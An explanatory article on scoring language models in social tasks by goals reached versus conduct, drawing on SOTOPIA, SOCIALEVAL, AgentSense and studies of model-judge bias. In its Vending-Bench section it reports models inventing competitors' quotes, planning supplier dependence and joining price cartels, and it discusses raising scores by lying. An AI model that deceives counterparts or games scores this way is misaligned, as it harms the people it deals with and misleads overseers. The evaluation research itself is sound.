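# Scoring the social behaviour of language models by goals reached or by conduct

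## Two ways to score a social interaction

Companies and researchers now give language models work that consists largely of dealing with people, such as settling a customer's complaint, haggling over a price or comforting someone who is upset. There are two broad ways to score how well a model does this work. An outcome score measures how close the model came to its goal by the end of the conversation. A process score measures how the model pursued that goal, whatever the result. The two scores often differ, so a developer who picks or trains a model by one of them can end up with a model that does badly on the other.

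Each score applies to an episode, which is one complete interaction from the first turn to the last. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a role-playing environment that has all the usual parts. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100 on his patio and someone else is interested. Each character has a private goal. The buyer wants the chair for $80, the seller wants $90, and neither can see the other's goal. They take turns to speak, gesture or act until one of them leaves or 20 turns have passed. Twenty turns are normally enough for people to finish most of the tasks. The scored model's counterpart can be a person or another model. Zhou and colleagues found that their models were highly influenced by their conversational partners, so a score always depends partly on the counterpart.

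When the episode is over, a judge assigns the scores. The judge can be a person, a short program that compares the final price with a limit, or a model judge, meaning a language model that reads the conversation and rates it. In *SOTOPIA*, crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-4 each gave both kinds of score. Goal completion is an outcome score from 0 to 10. It needs a range because a goal can be partly met, as in the chair example, where a price of $85 leaves each side $5 short of its goal. The rating for social rules is a process score from −10 to 0. Zhou and colleagues treat following the rules as a baseline, so a character can lose points for breaking them but earns none for following them.

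### One bicycle, four sales

Suppose a model is buying a used bicycle for someone. The seller will take no less than $200, the buyer will pay no more than $300, and neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Here are four ways the negotiation could go.

| Version | What the model does | Price | Saved, against the $300 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bargains honestly: asks about the bicycle's condition, points out the worn tyres, makes counter-offers | $230 | $70 |
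| B | Mentions a cheaper offer from a rival seller, who does not exist | $210 | $90 |
| C | Courteously accepts the seller's first price | $290 | $10 |
| D | Courteously accepts the seller's first price, which happens to be low | $220 | $80 |

Ranked by money saved, the order is B, D, A, C, so B comes first even though it lied. If the outcome score records only whether the model bought the bicycle within its limit, all four tie. A process score changes the order, depending on which quality is being scored. For honesty, B comes last and the other three tie. For bargaining skill, A comes first. For courtesy, C and D do very well, and B may do as well as A, since it is possible to lie politely.

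C and D are hard to score because the model does the same thing in both, and the $70 difference comes entirely from the seller's opening price. But the result in D may reflect good judgment rather than luck. A buyer that had looked up similar bicycles and knew $220 was cheap would have been sensible to accept at once. The conversation alone doesn't show whether the buyer knew this.

Version B, or something very close to it, has happened. The company Andon Labs has models run simulated vending-machine businesses, and its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having "a competing distributor quoting lower". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes in a test whose only instruction was to make more money than the other models. That test had a channel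 for complaints to management, but every email got the same automatic reply and nobody stepped in. The test is therefore evidence about what a model does when only money counts, and weaker evidence about what it does in a workplace where someone is checking.

An earlier model in the same simulation looks like the reverse case. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that testers found no deceptive behaviour, though the model still joined price cartels, and that its business result was much worse than its predecessors'. Honesty probably explains only part of that result. Opus 4.8 was also easy to cheat, and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

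The behaviour in version C is also familiar. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes how models' ordinary dispositions can go wrong when interests conflict and each side has private information. The model reveals too much too early, concedes too much, and prefers agreement even when the deal is bad for its principal, the person it acts for. In *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on scripted stories and also found that they strongly preferred kind and positive behaviour, even where it led them to miss the goal.

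### What "process" can mean

Papers use the word for at least four different things, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Manner is how the talk comes across, including its warmth, its pacing, and who gets to speak and for how long. People who teach communication had instruments for rating it well before there were chatbots to rate. *The Conversational Skills Rating Scale* gives a rater 25 behaviours to mark from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent), including asking questions, interrupting, and use of speaking time relative to the partner. Most of the 25 concern the voice or the body, so they don't apply to a model that communicates by text. For several, the best behaviour lies between two extremes. Opinions, for example, should be expressed in a way that is "neither too passive nor aggressive", so a rater has to use judgment and can't just count. The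 buyer in version C might lose a point on that item and score well on the rest.

A second meaning is compliance, meaning whether the model kept to the rules that bind it, including the rule against lying. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on a user's behalf, turns those agents' duties into checks that need no model judge. It concludes that an agreement does not certify that the agent represented its user faithfully. Such checks depend on the right records. In version B, someone who reads only the conversation cannot tell the buyer's lie about a better offer from an honest buyer's claim. Catching the lie requires a record of the offers the model actually had.

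A test can also score interpersonal skill, which is what Chen and colleagues mean when they call half of their test "process-oriented". They take 32 abilities from a psychological inventory and test whether a model can pick out the line of dialogue that shows a given one. Skill in this sense can be used honestly or dishonestly. A good con artist has a lot of it, and inventing a rival in version B is arguably more skilful than anything in version C.

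Finally, "process" can refer to private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it speaks. This is the usual sense in work on mathematics, where a rater marks the reasoning step by step. The counterpart never sees this text, but it can reveal things the spoken words don't. Andon Labs reported that Fable 5, while planning how to deal with a competitor, wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In the bicycle example, the reasoning might show whether the buyer in B knew that the rival was fictional, and whether the buyer in D had any grounds for thinking $220 was cheap. This assumes that the written reasoning matches whatever produced the behaviour, which is not guaranteed.

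### What "outcome" can mean

The simplest way to score an outcome is by whether the task was done, and all four bicycle buyers pass on that measure. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) describes some earlier tests of customer-service agents in which the agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the correct state. Chen and colleagues likewise mark each ending of a story 1 if the main character reached the goal and 0 otherwise.

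Value gained is a finer measure. In the bargaining games Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, two players divide a set of items, and each player's result depends on how much that player privately values the items they get. For the bicycle, the natural score is the buyer's saving as a fraction of the $100 between the two limits, which is 0.9 in version B and 0.1 in version C.

The last kind of outcome is the effect on the other person. *SOTOPIA* rates it from −5 to 5, where a negative number means that the relationship got worse. This effect is a result rather than part of the process, because it exists after the conversation ends. Good treatment tends to leave people feeling well treated, but people can feel that way after bad treatment too. The seller in version B may go home content, as long as he never finds out about the rival. The seller's ranking of the versions by money is the reverse of the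 buyer's. C brings him $90 more than his minimum, and B only $10.

Some tests score the result but also set a condition on how the parties reached it. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* introduces HICO-Bench, in which participants in an everyday situation have to arrive at a plan. The plan must fit both participants' private conditions and be supported by what they said, which should stop a lucky guess from counting as a success. Asking good questions earns no points in itself because, the paper argues, one participant may volunteer the decisive fact, or the other may already know it or draw it out by asking. This seems to me the best argument for scoring by outcome, because a checklist of good conduct can penalise a decent route just for being different. For example, a buyer who knows that the price offered for a bicycle is low shouldn't lose points for accepting it without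 haggling.

### Effective and appropriate

Communication researchers had worked on much the same problem in people. They call doing it well "competence", which Brian Spitzberg defined in 1988 as "the ability to interact well with others", an early definition quoted in the University of Kentucky's overview of the subject. The hard part is defining "well". The usual answer has two main parts. Communication should be effective, meaning that it achieves your goals, and appropriate, meaning that it follows the norms of the situation. *Understanding Competence*, a textbook page from Macmillan, credits this answer to work by Spitzberg and William Cupach in 1984, among others, and adds a third requirement, that communication be ethical and treat people fairly.

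Competent communication has to be both effective and appropriate. If effectiveness were enough, somebody who shouted until everyone gave in would count as a competent communicator, and so would the buyer in version B. Judging by appropriateness alone would count somebody who always gives in, offends nobody and never gets what they came for, like the buyer in version C. Appropriateness also depends on the setting, so no fixed list of good behaviours will work everywhere. Macmillan's *Understanding Communication Competence* gives the example of stories about your love life, which are out of place in a job interview but may be fine among close friends.

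Behaviour can be both appropriate and effective. In *Managing conflict appropriately and effectively*, Gross and Guerrero put 100 random pairs of business students through a simulated decision at work. The students generally saw an integrative style of handling conflict, which looks for a solution that suits both sides, as the most appropriate and the most effective. This finding is about perceived effectiveness, though, not a measured outcome such as a price. *The Conversational Skills Rating Scale* also treats appropriateness and effectiveness separately. After the 25 behaviours, it has five overall ratings, including one from inappropriate to appropriate and another from ineffective to effective, so a rater can score the same person high on one and low on the other.

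Effectiveness and appropriateness correspond roughly to outcome and process, but not in version B. A lie that the seller never detects is effective and seems entirely appropriate to the seller, so only the third requirement, fairness, rules it out. Someone also has to decide what is fair. Spitzberg (2000), in *What is good communication?*, argues that "good" mixes ethics with practical quality, and that any criterion for it carries ideological implications. For the bicycle, that could mean deciding whether the model, as buyer, may say "I can't go above $220" when it can. Many people who haggle would accept this as a normal part of bargaining, but a strict honesty check would count it as a lie, so the model's process score would depend on which standard someone chose before the conversation started.

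### Three questions for any score

Either kind of score has to be reliable. Different judges reading version A should give it about the same score, and so should the same judge on different days. It also matters whether a model can raise its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. A model could raise a score based on price by inventing a rival, or one based on courtesy by politely agreeing to everything.

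The third question is what the score shows about the model's ability to do well with other sellers. A single good price shows very little, as version D demonstrates. Testing the same buyer with many sellers who open at different prices would show more, because a buyer that always accepts the first price would overpay when a seller opens high.

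## Rating whole conversations with human and model judges

The most direct way to score an episode is to give a judge the whole conversation and ask for numerical scores. The judge can then score both outcome and process in one reading. *SOTOPIA* uses this method, and it is still a point of comparison for later tests of social ability.

### How SOTOPIA turns a conversation into seven ratings

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write 40 characters and 90 scenarios, then corrected them by hand. Each character has an age, a job, a personality, moral values and a secret. For each scenario, they drew five pairs of characters with a suitable relationship (relatives for a family dinner, for example), which made 450 tasks. The relationship also determines how much of each other's profiles the characters see. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secret, acquaintances see a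 few basic facts, and strangers see nothing. Each character pursues a private goal, as the buyer and seller of the antique chair do.

The judge reads the finished episode and gives each character seven ratings, with a written reason for each. Human judges see both characters' goals and backgrounds, so they know more than either character did.

| Rating | Range | What the judge looks for | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
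| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | Outcome |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money, goods or prospects gained or lost | Outcome |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship or the character's reputation improved or suffered | Outcome |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information the character gained | Mixed |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept its secret | Mixed |
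| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of social norms or the law | Process (compliance) |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | Process (manner) |

The knowledge rating mixes a skill with an outcome. Zhou and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to actively acquire information, but they ask the judge what the character learned. A talkative counterpart can raise that rating without any effort from the character.

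Scoring secrets mixes conduct with outcome, because a leak is something a character does, while the harm lies in what the counterpart knows afterwards. In one episode, a prisoner called Sasha wants a fellow inmate to confess. She begins by revealing that she covered up her brother's crime, but the other inmate still refuses, so the leak gains her nothing. Zhou and colleagues point out that revealing a secret can also build trust. With another inmate, the same disclosure might have helped Sasha, but it would still have lowered her score.

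Even the goal completion score doesn't measure only outcomes. Human judges are instructed to give 0 when a character misses its goal, but something above 0 if the character made an effort. A character who argues hard and fails can therefore score higher than one who gives up at once, although neither reaches the goal. Characters earn believability scores by playing their part, so one whose profile makes him rude can be rude and still score well. That is fine in a role-playing test but no use for judging a customer-service agent.

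The instructions also tie the ends of the scales to extreme events. A −10 for social rules means a serious crime, and a 5 for relationship means something like strangers becoming best friends. A character who wins a pizza in a negotiation gains about 1 point of material benefit. Pressing for more after the other side has made a generous offer is a minor breach that lowers the rules score by about a point. Ordinary polite conversations therefore score at or just below zero for rules, which affects the reliability figures considerably.

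### People and GPT-4 on the same tasks

To get a human baseline, Zhou and colleagues picked the 20 tasks hardest for GPT-4. They collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4, and 20 between two people. Nobody knew whether their partner was a person or a model.

When people and GPT-4 played against each other, people got closer to their goals. With GPT-4 as the judge, people averaged 5.95 for goal completion and GPT-4 averaged 4.85. Human judges gave them 6.53 and 5.25. GPT-4 did better on social rules, where the GPT-4 judge gave people −0.60 and GPT-4 a score of 0. The difference in rules was not statistically significant, so it is only a hint that people got better results partly by being pushier.

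The transcripts fit that explanation. When GPT-4 had a target of $454 for a phone, it sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so haggling could only take the price above its target. A human buyer with the same target opened at $400. GPT-4 also tended to propose compromises, while people held out for what they wanted. It wrote 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and often repeated the other side's point before answering it.

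All of this describes a model from June 2023 and is weak evidence of how current models negotiate. A more lasting problem is that a model can get a low rating because of its partner. In one task, two characters had to find out whether they had a friend in common. GPT-4 kept asking, its partner Llama 2 kept failing to answer, and both missed the goal. Someone who saw only GPT-4's goal rating would think GPT-4 was bad at the task.

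### How well the judges agree

Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled about 200 episodes to see whether human raters agreed with each other and whether GPT-4's ratings matched theirs. They recruited crowd workers through a qualifying test, which 43 of 235 candidates passed, and two workers rated each episode.

The researchers measured agreement between the workers by merging each 11-point scale into five equal bands and calculating Randolph's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by choosing at random and 1 when they always agree. The average over the seven ratings was 0.503, which means that two workers chose the same band about 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

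The researchers used correlation for GPT-4. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (exactly opposed). They calculated it separately for characters that models played and those that people played.

| Rating | Agreement between people (kappa) | GPT-4's correlation with people, models playing | GPT-4's correlation with people, humans playing |
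|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.95 | 0.22 | none given |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could, with some caution, stand in for human judges on some ratings when models play, but only on goal completion when people play. That conclusion fits the two right-hand columns.

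People agreed with each other most about secrets and social rules, and much less about whether a character had reached its goal, as the kappa column shows. The correlations give nearly the opposite order, with the three outcome ratings highest when models play. The high correlations alone therefore don't show that outcomes are easier to judge than conduct.

### Why a narrow range lowers a correlation

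Both patterns could have arisen because hardly anyone in these episodes broke a rule or leaked a secret. With GPT-4 as the judge, the four models averaged between −0.07 and −0.11 for rules and between −0.07 and −0.14 for secrets, on scales that go down to −10. Their averages for goal completion ranged from 4.10 to 7.62.

When scores hardly vary, even small disagreements can sharply lower the correlation between them. Statisticians call this range restriction. In this invented example of six episodes, a person and a model disagree by the same amounts on both ratings. The model's score is one point higher than the person's in episode 1, one point lower in episode 2, and identical in the rest.

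| Episode | Goal, person | Goal, model | Rules, person | Rules, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.98** | | **0.33** |

The model is equally accurate on both ratings, but the correlation is nearly perfect for goals and poor for rules. Kappa, by contrast, is higher for rules. If we merge each scale into five bands, all the scores for rules fall into the top band, so agreement is perfect and kappa is 1. For goals, one of the two disagreements crosses a boundary between bands, which lowers kappa to 0.79.

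Suppose each judge's score is the true quality of the conduct plus an independent error. The correlation between two judges' scores is V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the true quality across episodes and E is the variance of each judge's error. If E is 1, the same two judges would have a correlation of 0.9 on a set of episodes where V is 9, and 0.2 on a set where V is 0.25.

Other figures from the study seem to reflect the same problem. The researchers also tried Llama 2 as a judge, but no correlation was available for rules or secrets, which happens when one set of scores doesn't vary at all. When they gave GPT-4 more detailed descriptions of each scale, its correlation for rules went from 0.33 to −0.59, while the one for goals stayed at 0.71. The correlation for rules probably changed because it depended on a handful of episodes with a breach, and GPT-4 scored those differently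 with the new descriptions.

GPT-4 was also more lenient than people, which range restriction doesn't explain. People gave the same models averages of −0.36 to −0.67 for rules, roughly five to seven times the penalty GPT-4 gave, although they rated only a sample of the episodes. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings for rules and secrets were often higher than those of every human judge. Correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error, because adding two points to all of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged.

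Believability is a process rating, and human judges' averages for it varied widely, from 4.28 to 7.63, yet GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.45. The correlation was even lower, at 0.33, for knowledge, which is at least half an outcome rating and also had room to vary. The questions behind both ratings seem to be vague. People disagreed about believability (a kappa of 0.20), and no judge can closely track an average opinion that is itself unstable. The 2023 study therefore shows that GPT-4 could judge goals fairly well, but not that outcomes are easier to judge than conduct. It had too few breaches to show much about rules.

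### Judging conduct that is known to be bad

A fairer test needs episodes with enough bad conduct and a way of knowing where it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built such a set from a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each case correctly, and a program then inserts one fault into a copy of the run, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. This gave 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. Because each faulty run differs from a correct one by a single change, a judge gets credit only for flagging the faulty copy more often than the original.

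Comparing how often a judge flags faulty and correct runs shows whether it is detecting the faults. One judge, a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the correct originals exactly as often. It could not have detected these faults, because the text it received was the same in both cases.

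When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 correct runs. A judge that saw every step but had to judge only the reply did clearly worse on these faults, so the instruction mattered too. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged all 100 correct runs, so checking each step doesn't work with every judge.

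Model judges can therefore be very good at checking compliance with a written procedure, one kind of process score, if the record shows the breach and someone asks them to look for it. They were much worse at catching the one fault that consisted only of talk, a promise to the customer that the agent had invented. The judge that checked every step caught it in only 9 of 50 cases. This is worrying for social interactions, where most of the conduct is talk. However, the faults were artificial and the agent followed a script, so the exact rates may not carry over to real conversations.

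### Outcome bias

Process ratings from a judge who has read the ending may also be unreliable because people tend to think better of a decision when it turned out well, even if the result was due to luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated this outcome bias with 20 students and a list of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Every student judged two versions, placed far apart in the list, one in which the operation succeeds and one in which the man dies. They rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

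The doctor's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count, but they counted them anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and also found that outcomes affected how people rated decisions.

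Baron and Hershey counted it as a bias to judge a decision by its result only when the judge already has all the relevant information, which is why they told the students the exact risk of death. If the decision-maker may have known something that the judge doesn't, a good result is fair evidence of a good decision. For example, bicycle buyers C and D both accept the first price, and D pays $70 less. A judge who sees only the conversation could reasonably think it a little more likely that D knew the market. But if the judge has also seen that neither buyer looked anything up, rating D as more skilled would be a bias.

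*SOTOPIA* could easily have this bias because the same judge reads the whole episode, including the ending, before giving all seven ratings. A character might seem more natural or more polite because it got what it wanted.

### Do model judges share it?

There is some evidence that they do, although it comes from related tasks rather than dialogue. In the closest study, *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote software tests that should fail while a certain bug is present and pass once it is fixed. A model judge read the record of the work and rated its quality. The researchers separately ran each test against the real fix, which neither the writer nor the judge had seen, to check whether the test worked.

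The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good tests from bad ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good test is rated higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. The judge reached 0.728 without any test results, and 0.831 when it was given the result of running the test on the unfixed program. The record of the work was identical both times, so the extra 0.103 came from the result. Giving the judge the correct fix made almost no difference.

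This isn't quite outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense, because the result did help to predict whether the test was good. But a "process" rating from a judge who knows the result is still partly an outcome score, so comparing it with the outcome score counts the same information twice.

Yan and colleagues also asked how much a process rating adds for someone who already knows the visible result and the cost. They detected no gain with four judges of up to 14 billion parameters. A judge with 32 billion parameters raised the AUC by 0.050, but simple counts, such as how many files the writing model had read, provided most of that gain without a judge. The gain was largest where the visible result was least informative. The result of a negotiation can also be uninformative, since one good price could be luck, though the gain there would probably differ in size.

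Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested something closer to learning from experience. A model read about a run in which an agent had sensibly used the more reliable of two tools, which then failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from this, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run, given the lesson and both tools' full records. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

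The effect was clear in six of the 11 models and small or absent in the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It was much smaller where the records stated that failures were independent of each other, which suggests that some models were making a defensible guess that the tool had broken. A lucky success with the worse tool had no comparable effect. Nakayashiki also cites Almeida and colleagues (2024), who repeated a study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in models than in people.

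*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of model judges, meaning that a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final answer is correct. In a negotiation, such a judge would overlook a bad argument because the price was good.

A simple, direct test on dialogue would use pairs of conversations that are identical until the counterpart's last reply, which is yes in one and no in the other. Any difference in the ratings for politeness or honesty would then be due to the outcome. A developer who doesn't want to run the test can cut off the ending before asking for process ratings, or at least use separate judges for process and outcome.

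### How later benchmarks get their ratings

Two later benchmarks are narrower than *SOTOPIA*. In *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024) objected that *SOTOPIA*'s ratings are subjective, and that a character can agree to do something in conversation and then not do it. In their benchmark, characters move around and act in a simulated town, and the program scores them from its log of positions and actions. If the task is to hold a party, the score depends on how many guests turn up at the right place and time. For an appointment, the character gets full marks if both sides do what they arranged at the same time and place, and half if the location doesn't match. This is about as objective as an outcome score can be, but it leaves out conduct. Wang and colleagues say that they measure only the success of the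 task and leave people's feelings to future work, so a host who filled the party by lying about it would get full marks.

*AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the judges but gives them simpler questions. Its 1,225 scenarios come from 245 situations in film and television scripts, with details that would identify the source removed and each situation reused with different invented characters. Some scenarios have more than two characters, and a character can have several goals. The judge answers yes or no to whether the character achieved each goal, instead of giving a rating from 0 to 10. The character, the other characters and three model judges from different companies all answer, and the majority vote of the three model judges is the main score.

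To check the model judges, Mou and colleagues answered 584 of these questions by hand. GPT-4o gave the same answer 82% of the time, and the other two judges did so 79% and 74% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the correct answer was yes. If characters had achieved 80% of the goals in the sample, a judge that always answered yes would have been right 80% of the time. Mohammadi's flagged originals show how misleading such accuracy can be.

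The characters' self-reports were even less reliable. Llama-2-7b reported achieving 83% of its goals, while the judges' majority put the figure at 56%. GPT-4o's self-rating, though, matched the majority almost exactly, at 88%.

The choice of judge also made a large difference, especially for weak models. GPT-4o scored Llama-2-13b as achieving 17% of its goals, while Llama-3-70b scored it at 72%. For characters that GPT-4o played, the three judges' scores ranged only from 82% to 89%. Mou and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 tended to favour models from their own families when judging. A majority vote limits the influence of one outlying judge, but it helps less because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels of model judges on a different task, comparing answers to instructions, and found that their errors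 were too closely related for majority voting to raise accuracy dependably.

Better models make better judges. In that study, adding harmless padding to an answer swayed the weakest judge 55% of the time and the strongest judges about 13%. So the 2023 correlations for GPT-4 probably understate what a current model can do, but a bias towards longer answers could still affect ratings of conversation. GPT-4 wrote nearly three times as many words per turn as the people it played against, and a judge with that bias would have rated it somewhat higher as a result.

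*AgentSense* has a neater way to score how well characters keep secrets. After the conversation, Mou and colleagues give the other characters a multiple-choice question about the secret, rather than asking a judge whether it was given away. The answer is either right or wrong, so nobody has to decide how bad a leak was. The raw score needs a baseline, though, because models can guess from the background. GPT-4o answered 77% of these questions correctly after the conversations, but in a separate test on 100 questions it got 62% right before any conversation. Most of the 77% is therefore not evidence of how well the other characters kept their secrets.

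## Scripted stories: reaching the ending and recognising the skill

A test can avoid disagreements between judges by settling the right answers before any model takes it. For *SOCIALEVAL*, Jinfeng Zhou and colleagues did this by hiring screenwriters to write 153 branching stories. The model plays the main character and, at each turning point, picks the character's next line from two or three options, which determines the next scene. Each ending counts as a success or a failure, so the outcome score is the percentage of stories in which the character reaches the goal.

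The process score comes from 2,493 multiple-choice questions about the same stories. In each, the model picks the line that shows one of the 32 interpersonal abilities, such as persuasion or anger management, so the score measures how well the model recognises these skills.

An average story has six characters, about 100 lines of dialogue and nine or ten endings, of which one or two are successes. If every ending were equally likely, a player choosing at random would succeed about 15% of the time. The sample questions have four options each, so guessing would get about 25% of them right.

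### One story, scored twice

Jinfeng Zhou and colleagues illustrate both scores with the story of Ming Qin, who has just started middle school. Three bullies drag him into a restroom, corner him in a stall and threaten to take his money. His goal is to escape the bullying safely.

For the outcome score, the model chooses what he says. If he stands his ground and threatens to call a teacher, the bullies feel humiliated, beat him and take his money anyway. If he begs them to let him go and hands over everything he has, he gets away for now and can look for help. He can then confide in a teacher he trusts, ask his father to move house, or recruit others to take revenge. Later choices lead to endings such as a fight, a costly move, or the police stopping the bullying. The police ending fits his goal best. The model earns the point only if it reaches a successful ending, however sensible its earlier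 choices were.

For the process score, the model answers a question about persuasion in the restroom scene: what should Ming Qin say to escape safely, at least temporarily? In the right answer, he begs and hands over the money. In the wrong ones, he hands it over but says he'll report them, hands it over with a threat, or tells them to earn money honestly.

This process question is close to an outcome question, because it is about what will work. Other process questions have little to do with the character's goal. In one story, Li Xiang can control zombies and wants to grow stronger, whatever happens to anyone else. One question, about ethical competence, is what an ethically responsible Li Xiang would do. The option that fits is to order the zombies to jump off the tallest buildings, which would destroy the source of his power. A model could recognise ethical competence perfectly and still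 have a good reason not to use it when playing for the goal.

Some of the abilities are also not very social. Nearly two-fifths of the ability labels fall under self-management, which includes time management and organisation. One question is which line shows that Cinderella's stepsister can plan an outfit for a ball. A high process score is therefore only partial evidence that a model understands how to deal with people.

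### A wide gap and a narrow one

People did better than every model on both scores, but their lead was much larger for goals.

| Score | Average person | Best model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached, Chinese | 61.8% | 47.1% | 14.7 |
| Goals reached, English | 55.2% | 45.7% | 9.5 |
| Ability questions, Chinese | 80.2% | 77.6% | 2.6 |
| Ability questions, English | 79.1% | 75.5% | 3.6 |

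Jinfeng Zhou and colleagues report gaps of 23.8% in Chinese and 17.2% in English for goals, and 3.2% and 4.6% for ability questions. These percentages are relative to the human score. In Chinese, for example, the 14.7-point gap for goals is 23.8% of the human score of 61.8%.

Part of the difference between the gap on stories and the gap on ability questions is arithmetic, because a story requires several right choices in a row and a question requires only one. With about two options at each turning point and nine or ten endings, a typical route probably involves around three choices. A player who gets each choice right 85% of the time would succeed in 61% of such stories, and one who gets each right 78% of the time would succeed in 47%. These figures are very close to the real Chinese scores for people and the best model, so a gap of 7 points per choice would be enough to explain the gap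 of about 14 points per story. Seven points is still more than the 2.6-point gap on ability questions, but the smaller difference is weaker evidence that models know the skills without being able to use them.

The human scores are also rough, because they come from 20 graduate students who each did 14 stories and 160 questions, whereas the models did the whole test. The best human result on goals was 100%, so individual students differed a lot. GPT-4o translated the stories into English, and professional translators reviewed them. People may have done worse in English partly because the translations lost some cues.

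The models are also old. The highest scorers were DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3 Opus, none newer than early 2025. The scores are better evidence of how the two measures relate than of what current models can do.

### Kind choices that lose

The models' success also depended heavily on the type of goal the character had. These are the Chinese results for people and for DeepSeek-R1, which had the best overall score.

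| Type of story | What the main character does | Stories | People | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Works with others so that everyone gains | 25 | 60% | 58% |
| Negotiation | Bargains for the best result for themselves | 29 | 60% | 54% |
| Assistance | Helps someone | 26 | 70% | 54% |
| Altruism | Gives something up for others | 26 | 70% | 52% |
| Competition | Gains at others' expense | 27 | 55% | 32% |
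| Induction | Leads others into a loss | 10 | 65% | 27% |
| Conflict | Fights, at a cost to both sides | 10 | 38% | 30% |

Jinfeng Zhou and colleagues call the first four types prosocial and the last two antisocial. DeepSeek-R1 reached 54% of goals in prosocial stories and 28% in antisocial ones, while people reached 65% and 51%. About 15% of the endings in antisocial stories are successes, compared with 13% in prosocial stories, so the antisocial stories don't have fewer routes to success.

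Most of the average human lead over the model in antisocial stories comes from one of the two types, induction, where the character has to manipulate someone. In conflict stories, the other type, people did almost as badly as the model. There are only ten induction stories, and if each student's 14 stories were spread evenly over the seven types, each student played only two of them.

To see how the models' choices differed from people's, the researchers labelled every option as positive, neutral or negative in its feelings, thoughts and actions. They then selected stories with one successful ending that people reached and models did not, and compared the choices at the points where people and models chose differently. The models chose positive options more often than people did, and models whose choices were more like people's tended to reach more goals.

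Looking only at stories that models lost and people won can exaggerate such a pattern, because it leaves out every story where being kind worked. But the researchers found a similar preference across all the stories.

### Inability or unwillingness

A model that makes a kind choice and fails may not have recognised that the unkind line would work better, or it may have recognised this and avoided the line anyway, either on principle or out of a habit learned in training. The outcome score is 0 in both cases.

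The results for kind stories suggest that models miss goals because of inability rather than moral reluctance. DeepSeek-R1 trailed people by 16 points in assistance stories and 18 in altruism stories, where a model has no obvious moral reason to avoid the goal. The instructions were to choose the option most likely to achieve the character's goal, so a model that followed them and still chose an option that failed had misjudged what would happen. Stronger models also did better in antisocial stories. DeepSeek-R1 reached 28% of those goals, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, reached 13%.

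But inability doesn't easily explain why the gap was so much larger in induction stories than in conflict stories, or why models almost matched people at cooperation. Makers of chatbots train them to be helpful and harmless, so a model might avoid manipulating someone even in a story. The students said they could adapt to different characters, including unpleasant ones. It may be harder for models to separate a role from their usual behaviour, which would be unwillingness only in a loose sense.

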